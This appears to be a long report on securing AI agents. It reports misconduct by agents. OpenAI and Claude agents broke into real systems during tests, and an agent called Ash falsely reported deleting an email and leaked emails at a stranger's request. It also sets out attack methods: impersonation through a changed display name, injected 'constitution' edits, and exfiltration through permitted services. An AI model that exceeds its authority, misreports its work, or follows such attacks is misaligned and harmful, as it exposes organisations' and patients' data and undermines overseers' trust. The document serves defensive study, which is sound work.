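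This reply shows that training helps, but David C doesn't deny that. His main point is about guarantees, and the new results don't change it. A parameterised query protects a value whatever an attacker writes, whereas a test covers only the attacks people have tried. The comparison with employees is also weaker than it looks, because a fraudster has to deceive each employee separately, while one injection can work on every copy of a model.

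A very low attack success rate is probably good enough for low-stakes tasks, such as comparing prices while logged out, but not for bank transfers or a company's customer records, where a single successful attack can do lasting damage. David C suggests judging the possible harm as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. Before deployment, a company can list what an attacker could do with each tool and remove the tools whose risk it won't accept.

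### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Detection can stop some of the injections that get past the model's training. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Some products also use a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the coding tests, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. Against Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance at such low rates.

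Anthropic says an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. But if the same wording tends to fool both, the combined miss rate can approach 10%, so a developer should measure the layers together.

Limits on access still work when both layers miss an attack. A browser agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't move the user's money, even if an injection succeeds, but it can't help with the bank statement either. Anthropic's block on financial websites had the same effect. Site-level permissions are less restrictive, since the user can allow access to one site for one task, but the agent is exposed to everything on that site, including messages from strangers.

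More elaborate designs separate reading untrusted content from choosing actions. David C cites 2025 work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on such designs, and a later paper by some of the same researchers that compares architectures for different uses. Kim and colleagues note that using separate models to plan and carry out steps allows finer security boundaries.

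Suppose a user asks a browser agent to look up a delivery date on a shop's website and add it to her calendar. One model receives only her request and writes a plan: open the order page, get the date, create the calendar entry. A second model reads the page but has no tools and may return only a date. The runtime checks that the output is a date before it creates the entry. An injection on the page can still make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't make the agent send an email, because the plan contains no such step and the injected instruction never reaches the first model.

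The design becomes awkward when the plan should change because of something on the page. For example, an order might be delayed and the shop might ask whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. The planning model can't read the question, so the agent has to stop and ask the user. Letting the planning model read the page would be more convenient, but it would expose the model to injected instructions again. A summary could also carry hidden instructions because it is free text, so the runtime can show it to the user but shouldn't pass it to the planning model.

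Routine tasks with known steps therefore lose little from this separation. Open-ended work on unfamiliar sites, which is a large part of what people want browser agents for, loses the most. A company can measure the effect by running its usual tasks with and without the separation and counting how many the agent finishes without help. It may then use the strict design for work that involves customer data and allow the agent more freedom in a browser with no logins.

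### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Resistance to injection doesn't help when an attacker can give the agent a task that appears to come from the user. In July 2026, researchers at Manifold Security showed that other browser extensions could do this to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists this finding among four against AI agents that appeared within about ten days.

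An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, involved the same connection between Anthropic's website and its extension. The security company LayerX found in May that the extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts placed there by other extensions. Anthropic's extension checked which website a command came from but not what was running the script. An extension that had asked for no permissions could therefore send Claude any prompt, get around the user's confirmation and reach Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

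Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that a rogue extension could still start those tasks, because Claude's extension responded to clicks on the page without checking whether a person had made them. Browsers mark clicks that a script generates, so this check would have been simple to add.

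The nine tasks include reading Gmail, Google Docs and the calendar, and changing sales records in Salesforce. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needs a rogue extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, which makes the flaw narrower than an injection on a public web page. Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic in May. According to TechRadar, the attack still worked when the researchers tested version 1.0.80 on 7 July, eight releases after the ClaudeBleed fix.

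Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 on the CVSS scale in the default mode, where the user must approve the forged task, and 9.6 if the user has turned on "Act without asking". The approval box may protect users less than the difference between the scores suggests, because a request to read the calendar looks ordinary, and most testers in Anthropic's approval study let even a dangerous command through.

A complete fix would reject script-generated clicks and also verify what is calling the extension, because checking only the click could leave other ways to send the same command. Until then, Malwarebytes advises users to turn off "Act without asking". A company can also run the agent in a separate browser profile that has no other extensions and is logged in only to the accounts the task needs.

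## A healthcare company's nine agents: from audit to layered controls

Claude for Chrome took orders from other extensions because it didn't check who was giving them. Agents that people can reach by chat or email have a similar weakness. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February when twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. A month later, Maiti used their results in *Caging the Agents* (2026) to plan defences for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company.

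### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

The researchers used six agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a Discord connection, and files for long-term memory. It could run any shell command and change its own standing instructions. Each agent also had an owner who controlled its permissions, but most attacks came from other people.

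The agents often obeyed these people anyway. Two agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Another researcher blamed an agent called Ash for a lost email, claimed that time was short, and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher.

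An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it without removing the number. The second request didn't mention the number, so a filter for suspicious requests would probably have let it through too.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In a channel where they had already made suspicious requests, Ash checked their permanent user ID and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of those requests and accepted the display name. The researcher then got Ash to delete its memory and settings files and reassign administrative access. Several of OpenClaw's channel adapters had relied on display names because of a flaw in their code, but in this case the error was in the model's response.

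Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. Ash refused about half the time, but after each refusal the researcher reworded the instructions until Ash complied. Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without being asked, sent the link to another agent.

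Ash also reported work it hadn't done. A researcher asked it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email program and said the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Most of the attacks that worked sounded like ordinary office requests. Cruder attacks failed, and one agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake authority tags.

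The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers looked for single examples and didn't record every failed attempt. Shapira and colleagues add in a later version of the paper that their setup ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations. OpenClaw isn't meant for several users, and its makers advise against giving untrusted people direct access to it through channels such as Discord. Any company that puts an agent in a shared channel takes the same risk.

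Like the containers in the GuardFall survey, the virtual machines could not protect the emails, memory files and permissions that the agents could already use.

### Six threats to the fleet

Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure and founder of nFactor Technologies. He doesn't name the company that runs the nine agents, but writes that its subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. Each agent had its own virtual machine in Google's cloud and used Claude through Amazon's cloud. Maiti groups the risks into six "domains" and rates each one.

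| Threat | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Twelve keys in one agent's shell settings | Critical |
| Harmful commands | An agent changes another agent's settings | Critical |
| Data sent out over the network | An agent sends query results to an attacker's address | Critical |
| Access to patient databases | An agent gives records to somebody with no right to them | Critical |
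| Injected instructions and false identities | An impostor uses the owner's display name | High |
| Configuration drift | Machines run different software versions and protections | Medium |

The ratings reflect the law as well as the technology. HIPAA, the US law on health data, requires companies to report unauthorised disclosures of patient data within 60 days. If Ash had held patients' emails, sending out the 124 records could have been a reportable breach.

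Configuration drift is when machines that should be alike gradually become different, for example because somebody updates one and forgets another. Maiti found two versions of Node.js (the program that runs OpenClaw's code) and protections missing on some machines. The "Medium" rating seems too low for this threat, because drift can leave any of the other protections missing on one machine, and an attacker needs only one such machine.

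### Three machine images in five weeks

The company set up its agents' machines from an image with the operating system and OpenClaw already installed. It made three versions.

The 3 February image had no firewall or other hardening. The 16 February image blocked incoming connections except SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. It also blocked repeated login attempts, installed security updates automatically, switched off a printing service that accepted connections from any network, and restricted access to the files that held credentials.

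These changes made it harder to break in but did not limit what an agent could send out. The 9 March image began to address this by logging outgoing connections and adding a DNS filter, which refuses to look up the addresses of blocked websites. A program that already has a server's numerical address can usually bypass such a filter.

A new image doesn't change machines that are already running. The February image was supposed to end the practice of keeping keys in shell settings, but an audit on 11 March still found keys there on two machines. Those machines may have come from the older image, or somebody may have put the keys back later. Maiti doesn't report which image each machine used. The company could record this for every machine and rebuild any that has an outdated image, which would also remove changes made by hand.

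### The audit of 11 March

An audit agent built on OpenClaw inspected all nine machines and found four problems that Maiti rates as high. One machine had the twelve keys in its shell settings, and another had a key for Amazon's model service in its own. On two machines, every local account could read the file that held the agent's credentials. Six of the nine machines had no findings above "low".

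The company fixed the four high-severity findings the same day with automated procedures that removed the keys from the shell settings, restricted the credential files to the account that owned them, and confirmed the changes. Four medium-severity findings on two machines stayed open. They involved settings files scattered around the agents' working folders, and at least one of these files contained tokens. Maiti gives no deadline for fixing them and doesn't say whether anyone formally accepted the risk.

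He marks the high findings as "remediated" but reports no key rotation. Other programs on the machine could have read the keys, so the company should have treated them as compromised and replaced them. The automated procedures also backed up the shell settings before removing the keys, so the backups probably still contain the keys. Programs already running would have kept their copies until they were restarted.

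The new file permissions don't protect the credentials from the agent itself, which normally runs under the account that owns the file. An injected instruction could still make the agent read every key. To prevent this, the company has to keep the keys away from the agent, and one of the four layers Maiti plans does so.

### The four planned layers

Maiti wants to move the agents to Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on a group of machines. If an instruction hidden in a document made an operations agent collect customer records and send them to a stranger, each layer of controls would limit the attack at a different point.

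The labels come first because they affect how the model reads the document. The runtime marks quoted messages, chat history and tool results as untrusted. It also adds an "envelope" to each incoming message with the sender's identity, the channel and the time. The model is instructed to rely only on this envelope to identify the sender. It is given five written rules, including not to treat quoted text as a command and to ask the user when in doubt.

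If the model follows the hidden instruction anyway and runs a malicious command, gVisor limits the damage. Programs in an ordinary container send their requests directly to the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most requests itself. The command can still damage files inside the agent's container, but reaching the host or another agent is much harder. Maiti reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading files takes 20 to 40% longer.

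The command may also look for keys to steal. With a credential proxy, the agent's container has none. The agent sends its request to a separate container, which adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The proxy can also limit the number and size of requests and the services they go to. An attacker who controls the agent can still make requests through the proxy, but can't steal the keys for later use, so the company wouldn't have to replace every key each time an agent is compromised.

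Finally, the command tries to send the records out. Egress control lets each type of agent contact only a short list of addresses. Research agents can reach a model provider, GitHub and the project-management service Linear, while operations agents can reach a model provider, Slack and Telegram. The network blocks and logs everything else.

| Layer | Still stops, if the others fail | Still allows |
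|---|---|---|
| Labels on untrusted text | Some injections, before the agent acts | Any injection that the model follows despite the label |
| gVisor | Most attempts to reach the host or other agents | Damage to anything inside the container |
| Credential proxy | Theft of keys, unless the attacker also reaches the host | Harmful requests through the proxy |
| Egress control | Transfers to an attacker's own server | Transfers through permitted services |

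The layers are less independent than they appear in the table. The proxy runs on the same host as the agent, and that host normally enforces the network rules too. An attacker who escapes from gVisor and gains full control of the host could probably read the proxy's keys and change those rules. A proxy on a separate machine would remain protected.

### Why the labels are the weakest layer

Maiti calls the labels and rules "the most brittle" of the four layers. They are only more text in the prompt, like OpenClaw's notes on messages from other agents, while the other layers are ordinary software. He reports that in tests the labels made the agents less likely to obey injected instructions, but he gives no figures.

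He describes the envelope as cryptographically structured but mentions no digital signature that a program could check. The envelope should still help against impersonation through a changed display name, because the runtime fills in the sender's identity. But the model controls how that identity is used, and it may be manipulated into making an exception.

This matters because the defence relies heavily on the labels. Maiti matches each case from *Agents of Chaos* with the layers that address it. For three of them, he lists only this layer: the impostor, the editable constitution, and the researcher who pressured Ash to delete more and more of its memory to make up for a privacy violation. For the leak of the 124 emails, he also lists egress control. But Ash sent them in reply to a request, and a rule that lets an agent answer people on a chat service won't block such a reply.

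*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) classifies seven of the eleven cases as failures of identity or authorisation and proposes a stricter identity check. Every user signs each message with a secret key, and a gateway on a separate machine checks the signature. The gateway also rejects copies of earlier messages and any message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off. Before each tool call, it applies the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message, so hidden text claiming that the owner approved an action can't change whose permissions apply.

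Kodathala tested 15 models in eight scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*. Without the gateway, the fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive of them refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15. Kodathala developed the gateway and drew the scenarios from the same incidents that motivated its design, so the result shows that its rules cover known attacks but doesn't show how well they would work against new ones.

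The gateway also has practical limits. When Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools switched on, the model used those and bypassed the gateway. An injection can also still misuse any permission the current user has. The gateway would stop a stranger from ordering Ash to release emails, but it would not stop the same order hidden in a document that the owner asks Ash to read. In a banking test, it blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

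### Permitted services as a way out

Egress control has a gap too, because attackers can use the permitted services. All Slack customers receive automated messages through the address on the operations agents' list, and all Telegram bots share one address. An attacker with an account on either service could receive stolen records without the agent contacting a forbidden address. Research agents could also upload data to an attacker's project on GitHub.

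The credential proxy could close part of this gap by accepting only the company's own Slack channels and GitHub projects. In Maiti's design, however, the proxy and the agent run in the same Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that share a network connection, and the standard network rules apply to the whole pod. The agent could therefore bypass the proxy and contact Slack directly with a key the attacker supplied in the injected text. It would be safer to run the proxy in a separate pod and let the agent contact only the proxy.

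The address lists also need upkeep. Standard Kubernetes rules use numerical addresses, which large services change often. Maiti notes that the company would have to update the rules regularly or install a tool that can filter by domain name. Developers will ask for exceptions when they try out new services, and each exception needs an end date or it becomes another permanent route out of the network.

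None of the four layers controls what an agent may read from a patient database, although Maiti rates this threat as critical and claims that the architecture covers all six threats. When he describes the threat, he mentions the right measures, which are to limit the rows and columns an agent can see and to log its queries. A database account with few permissions would enforce those limits even if all four layers failed.

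### Choosing and updating a sandbox

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared gVisor with four other products on one server. One of the four, Daytona, uses ordinary containers, and the other three use microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. The researchers checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 system features that past exploits had used, and ran 28 checks for information about the host that the sandbox should hide. They also counted the flaws published over 24 months in each product's engine, the software that isolates the code.

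| Product | Type | Exploited features within reach (of 14) | Leaks about the host (of 28) | Engine flaws | Of these, possible escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Second kernel | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

These results support the choice of gVisor. It reveals the host's total memory size and hardware model, but these leaks matter less than a way out of the sandbox would. However, a feature that sandboxed code can reach isn't necessarily exploitable, and the number of published flaws depends on how hard people look for them. Microsandbox's count of zero is weak evidence of safety because its engine has no public programme of fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of malformed inputs to find bugs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov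 therefore leave Microsandbox out of their ranking on flaws, and they give no overall ranking.

Daytona's result also shows that a sandbox's security depends on its settings as well as its type. Daytona starts its containers in a privileged mode that switches off several of the operating system's protections. The researchers looked at seven protections that an operator might add, and five would require changes to Daytona's source code.

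The makers of the engines typically published a fix on the day they announced a flaw. This is weak evidence of how fast they work, since they had coordinated the announcements to come out once the fix was ready. Operators then have to wait for a product to adopt the new engine version, and that delay ranged from none to more than 471 days. Arrakis last changed its engine version in February 2025, so it can't contain the fix for a possible escape that the engine's makers announced in May 2026. The default engine version for self-hosted e2b had gone 399 days without an update.

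gVisor avoids this delay because the engine and the product are the same, but the company still has to install each new version. For any other sandbox, it should record the version of the engine as well as that of the product, or it may wrongly conclude from an up-to-date product that it has the latest fixes.

The comparison assumes a single operator who runs untrusted code on its own machines, which roughly fits this fleet. It leaves out attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes, such as Kubernetes, which the company would be adding. Moving to Kubernetes could also weaken the isolation between agents. Each agent now has its own virtual machine, but Kubernetes may place several on one machine, with only gVisor between them. The company could keep agents that handle patient data on machines of their own.

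### An audit agent with access to everything

The audit agent, Tony, can log in to all nine machines. It searches files and command histories for credentials, checks file permissions, compares settings across machines, and confirms that every agent has the current rules for handling untrusted text. Anyone who takes control of Tony gains access to all nine machines, a problem Maiti calls the "audit agent paradox".

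An attacker might be able to attack Tony without contacting it. Tony reads files that the other agents can write, so a compromised agent could leave an instruction in one of those files. Tony also has the standard rules against injection, but they belong to the layer that Maiti trusts least.

The company limits Tony in three ways. Tony's cloud account can only be used to manage the fleet, other users of its machine can't read its credentials, and Google's cloud records its administrative actions in a log that Tony can't change or delete.

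An intruder couldn't erase that log, but it covers changes to the cloud setup and wouldn't normally show which commands Tony runs after logging in to a machine. An investigator would most want to see those commands, so the company would have to send each machine's own records to storage that Tony can't change.

Tony is also allowed to change how the cloud project records activity. In Google's cloud, the permission for this normally also lets its holder change access rights. Maiti writes that Tony can use it only for logging. The company should test this by having Tony's account try to grant itself another permission.

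Maiti suggests replacing the agent with ordinary scanners, or separating the system that finds problems from the one that fixes them. Both seem better than the current design. A short script can find a key in a settings file or a file with the wrong permissions, and no text in that file can make it do something else. The script would need only read access. A separate program could then make a few fixed repairs, such as correcting permissions, and leave anything else to a person.

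Separate checks would also make the results more reliable. Maiti writes that checks after the repairs of 11 March confirmed a clean state, but doesn't say whether anything other than Tony ran them. Ash reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox, so an agent's own report is poor evidence of a repair.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Maiti reports results from a 90-day deployment, but the dates he gives run from 3 February to 11 March, which is 36 days. Ninety days from the first image would have ended on 4 May, but the paper is dated March. The fleet may have started earlier, but that would not explain why he writes that the three images span the 90 days when they span 34.

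The abstract describes the four layers as "developed and deployed", but a later section calls the Kubernetes system the "current migration target". A table of each version's controls puts gVisor, the credential proxy and the address lists only under that target. The company had already given all nine agents the written rules, and Maiti's speed measurements suggest he had at least tried gVisor. The address lists look like a draft, because they include Anthropic's address but not Amazon's, which the fleet uses to reach Claude.

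Maiti's count of the attacks that the design covers also varies. He claims all eleven cases from *Agents of Chaos* in the abstract and nine in the conclusion. His table supports eight, plus partial protection in the case of the researcher who pressured Ash into deleting its memory. Of the other two, one concerns censorship by a model provider, which he considers out of scope, and the other is useful cooperation between agents, which needs no defence.

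Even those eight reflect a judgement about which layer should help. Maiti doesn't report repeating the attacks against the new design, and he describes only one audit, so there is no earlier count of findings to compare with. He also helped to build the system he is assessing, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. But he publishes the open findings and admits that the labels are weak, which makes his account more credible.

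The materials Maiti says he is releasing as open source include an artificial test fleet for checking the controls. A team could load it with invented patient records and repeat the attacks from *Agents of Chaos*, first with all four layers on and then with each one switched off in turn. The tests should include the polite request for a list of emails, because that attack needs no stolen key, forbidden address or sandbox escape.

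## When the agent itself exceeded its authority: detection, notification and repair

Maiti's controls are meant for agents that somebody has manipulated. In several incidents in 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems with no attacker involved, while working on tasks their own developers had set them in training or testing.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the US), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government agency Services Australia runs the site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

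The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was assigned to research medical spending. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the model opened patient records or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

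Accounts of the agent's other activity differ. BOL News reports that officials described its contact with three more government websites as authorised access to public information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, says only that the agent accessed three other systems. The officials may be right about what the agent obtained, but the failed attempt at the Institute also matters because, if a monitor had flagged it, somebody might have stopped the agent before it reached the Medicare portal.

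### Twelve weeks until the first email

Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI's security team found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and recorded it internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message at 2:12 pm the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

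Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay mattered because the flaw let anyone run instructions on the portal's server without an account. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days before the people who could fix it did. They had begun to repair and harden the portal by 14 September, one working day after they first read the email.

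OpenAI says that it learned of the breach only in August and that its models took actions it did not intend. Its email described what the model had reached and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. On 29 September the company apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's admission in the apology, "We also should have handled our response better." In early October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and outlined new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

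On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its rapid review. It has not published the findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the review showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That is hard to reconcile with an intrusion that the agency missed for almost three months. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the intrusion had exposed gaps in the country's defences. Outsiders can't check Marles's claim until the government publishes the findings.

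### How Anthropic found its own incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

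Anthropic tested Claude models by having them break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environments Anthropic used, the prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

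Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 had put its package, had automatically removed the package after about an hour, but evidently nobody had traced it to Anthropic.

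Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, although it still relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

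Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in August whether it could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones. In a follow-up letter on 2 September, he complained that the company had not fully answered and had withheld its logs. He also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The record supports him on that last point, since Anthropic started looking only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic says it withheld most of the logs to protect the affected organisations, and it later released the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

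### What Anthropic stopped, resumed and changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, gives the state of the pauses at that date.

| Activity | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Running again after a brief pause |
| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed under new rules for the testers |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Most training resumed after several weeks, some environments still paused |

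Before resuming the internal evaluations, Anthropic added a classifier that detects models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When triggered, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. A check of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's sandbox. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, and Anthropic was still fixing them.

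Outside testers now have to keep evaluations off the internet by default and verify this before each one starts. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way. Prompts must state what is in scope and should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the network is misconfigured, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the model to dismiss signs that it is online.

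The post also describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in April, so it was not a response to these incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### A first explanation that did not last

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. It based this on Claude repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

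Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but it is not a complete repair because the models' tendency toward harmful actions remains. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behavior on real systems.

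### Days to detection and notification

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare portal.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Event to detection | Notification | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 days | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April, day unknown | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 27 July | 3 days |
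| Anthropic's fourth | January, day unknown | August at the earliest | At least 182 days | Date unknown | Unknown |

If OpenAI found the Medicare incident before 12 August, the first interval was shorter and the second longer, but the total is still 83 days. Anthropic sent the notices for its first three incidents on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one organisation on 30 July. Casar's letter seems to date the internal research model's incident to June, which would put detection 24 to 53 days later. The date of the Mythos 5 incident is unknown.

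Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to detect its earliest incidents but much faster to report them. OpenAI had far more runs to search, which may explain part of its delay in detection. It can't explain the delay in reporting, because the incident was already on record by then.

### Test environments belong in the scope

The agents in these incidents all ran in training or evaluation, so a company that lists only its customer-facing agents for hardening would have left them out. Developers often switch safeguards off in these settings to measure what a model can do, which is reasonable only if the environment has no route to real systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. But the same conditions can easily arise in an ordinary company, for example when a test copy of a support agent still has a working payment key.

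The scope should therefore include any environment, including a supplier's, where an agent can reach a live network, real credentials or real data. Documents and assurances are not enough to show that a test environment is closed, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that theirs was open. Before each series of tests, somebody can try to contact an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The contract with a supplier should specify who does this.

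### Records of actions and authority

Both companies had kept records of what their agents did. Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents in a day, but before that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. None of the four test prompts specified which systems were in scope, so a program could not have checked each action against a written limit.

A useful record would contain the task, who assigned it, the systems and operations it covers, and every tool call with its destination and result. For the Medicare agent, the record might have limited the task to reading public pages on a few government websites. Ordinary code could then have raised an alarm when the agent created a file on a server.

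Such a check should not depend on the agent's explanation. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Network logs are a separate source of evidence. Casar asked whether anyone had collected them for these tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. Every operator should be able to answer both questions about its own agents.

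### A contact and a deadline for outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently notify at their own discretion and would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until there is one, an operator can set its own deadline. Anthropic's three days included a weekend, so a few days seems realistic for a first notice. That notice should cover what the agent did, when, and which data and systems it touched. The cause can be explained later, as Anthropic's early explanation shows.

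The notice also has to reach someone who can act. A company whose own agent has broken in should contact the security team directly, rather than use a public inbox meant for strangers who notice flaws, and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. OpenAI probably could have done so, since Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. If the affected organisation doesn't respond, the national cybersecurity agency may be able to reach it.

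Recipients can shorten the delay too. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the email waited almost 36 hours for a daily check of the inbox. Sending new messages straight to that centre would have saved most of that time.

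## What a documented hardening process should contain

A documented hardening process sets out in advance what the company runs, what it tests, who repairs a flaw and by when, whom to tell, and who should receive a notice like OpenAI's. Governments and companies published a lot of advice on such processes in 2026. Of the main texts, only the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and it applies to makers of products, not to everyone who runs an agent.

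### Guidance from governments and vendors

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote together, gives the fullest advice. The agencies say every agent should have its own identity in a registry, and other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Systems should also check permissions at each request, because an approval given at start-up can go out of date. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their logs.

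The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An operator whose agent moves money or reads patient data is going against that advice and should record why.

The guidance lists more than 100 practices without ranking them, and some are much weaker than others. For example, the agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but if those agents are copies of one model, the same injected text can manipulate all of them. A fixed limit in the payments system protects money better.

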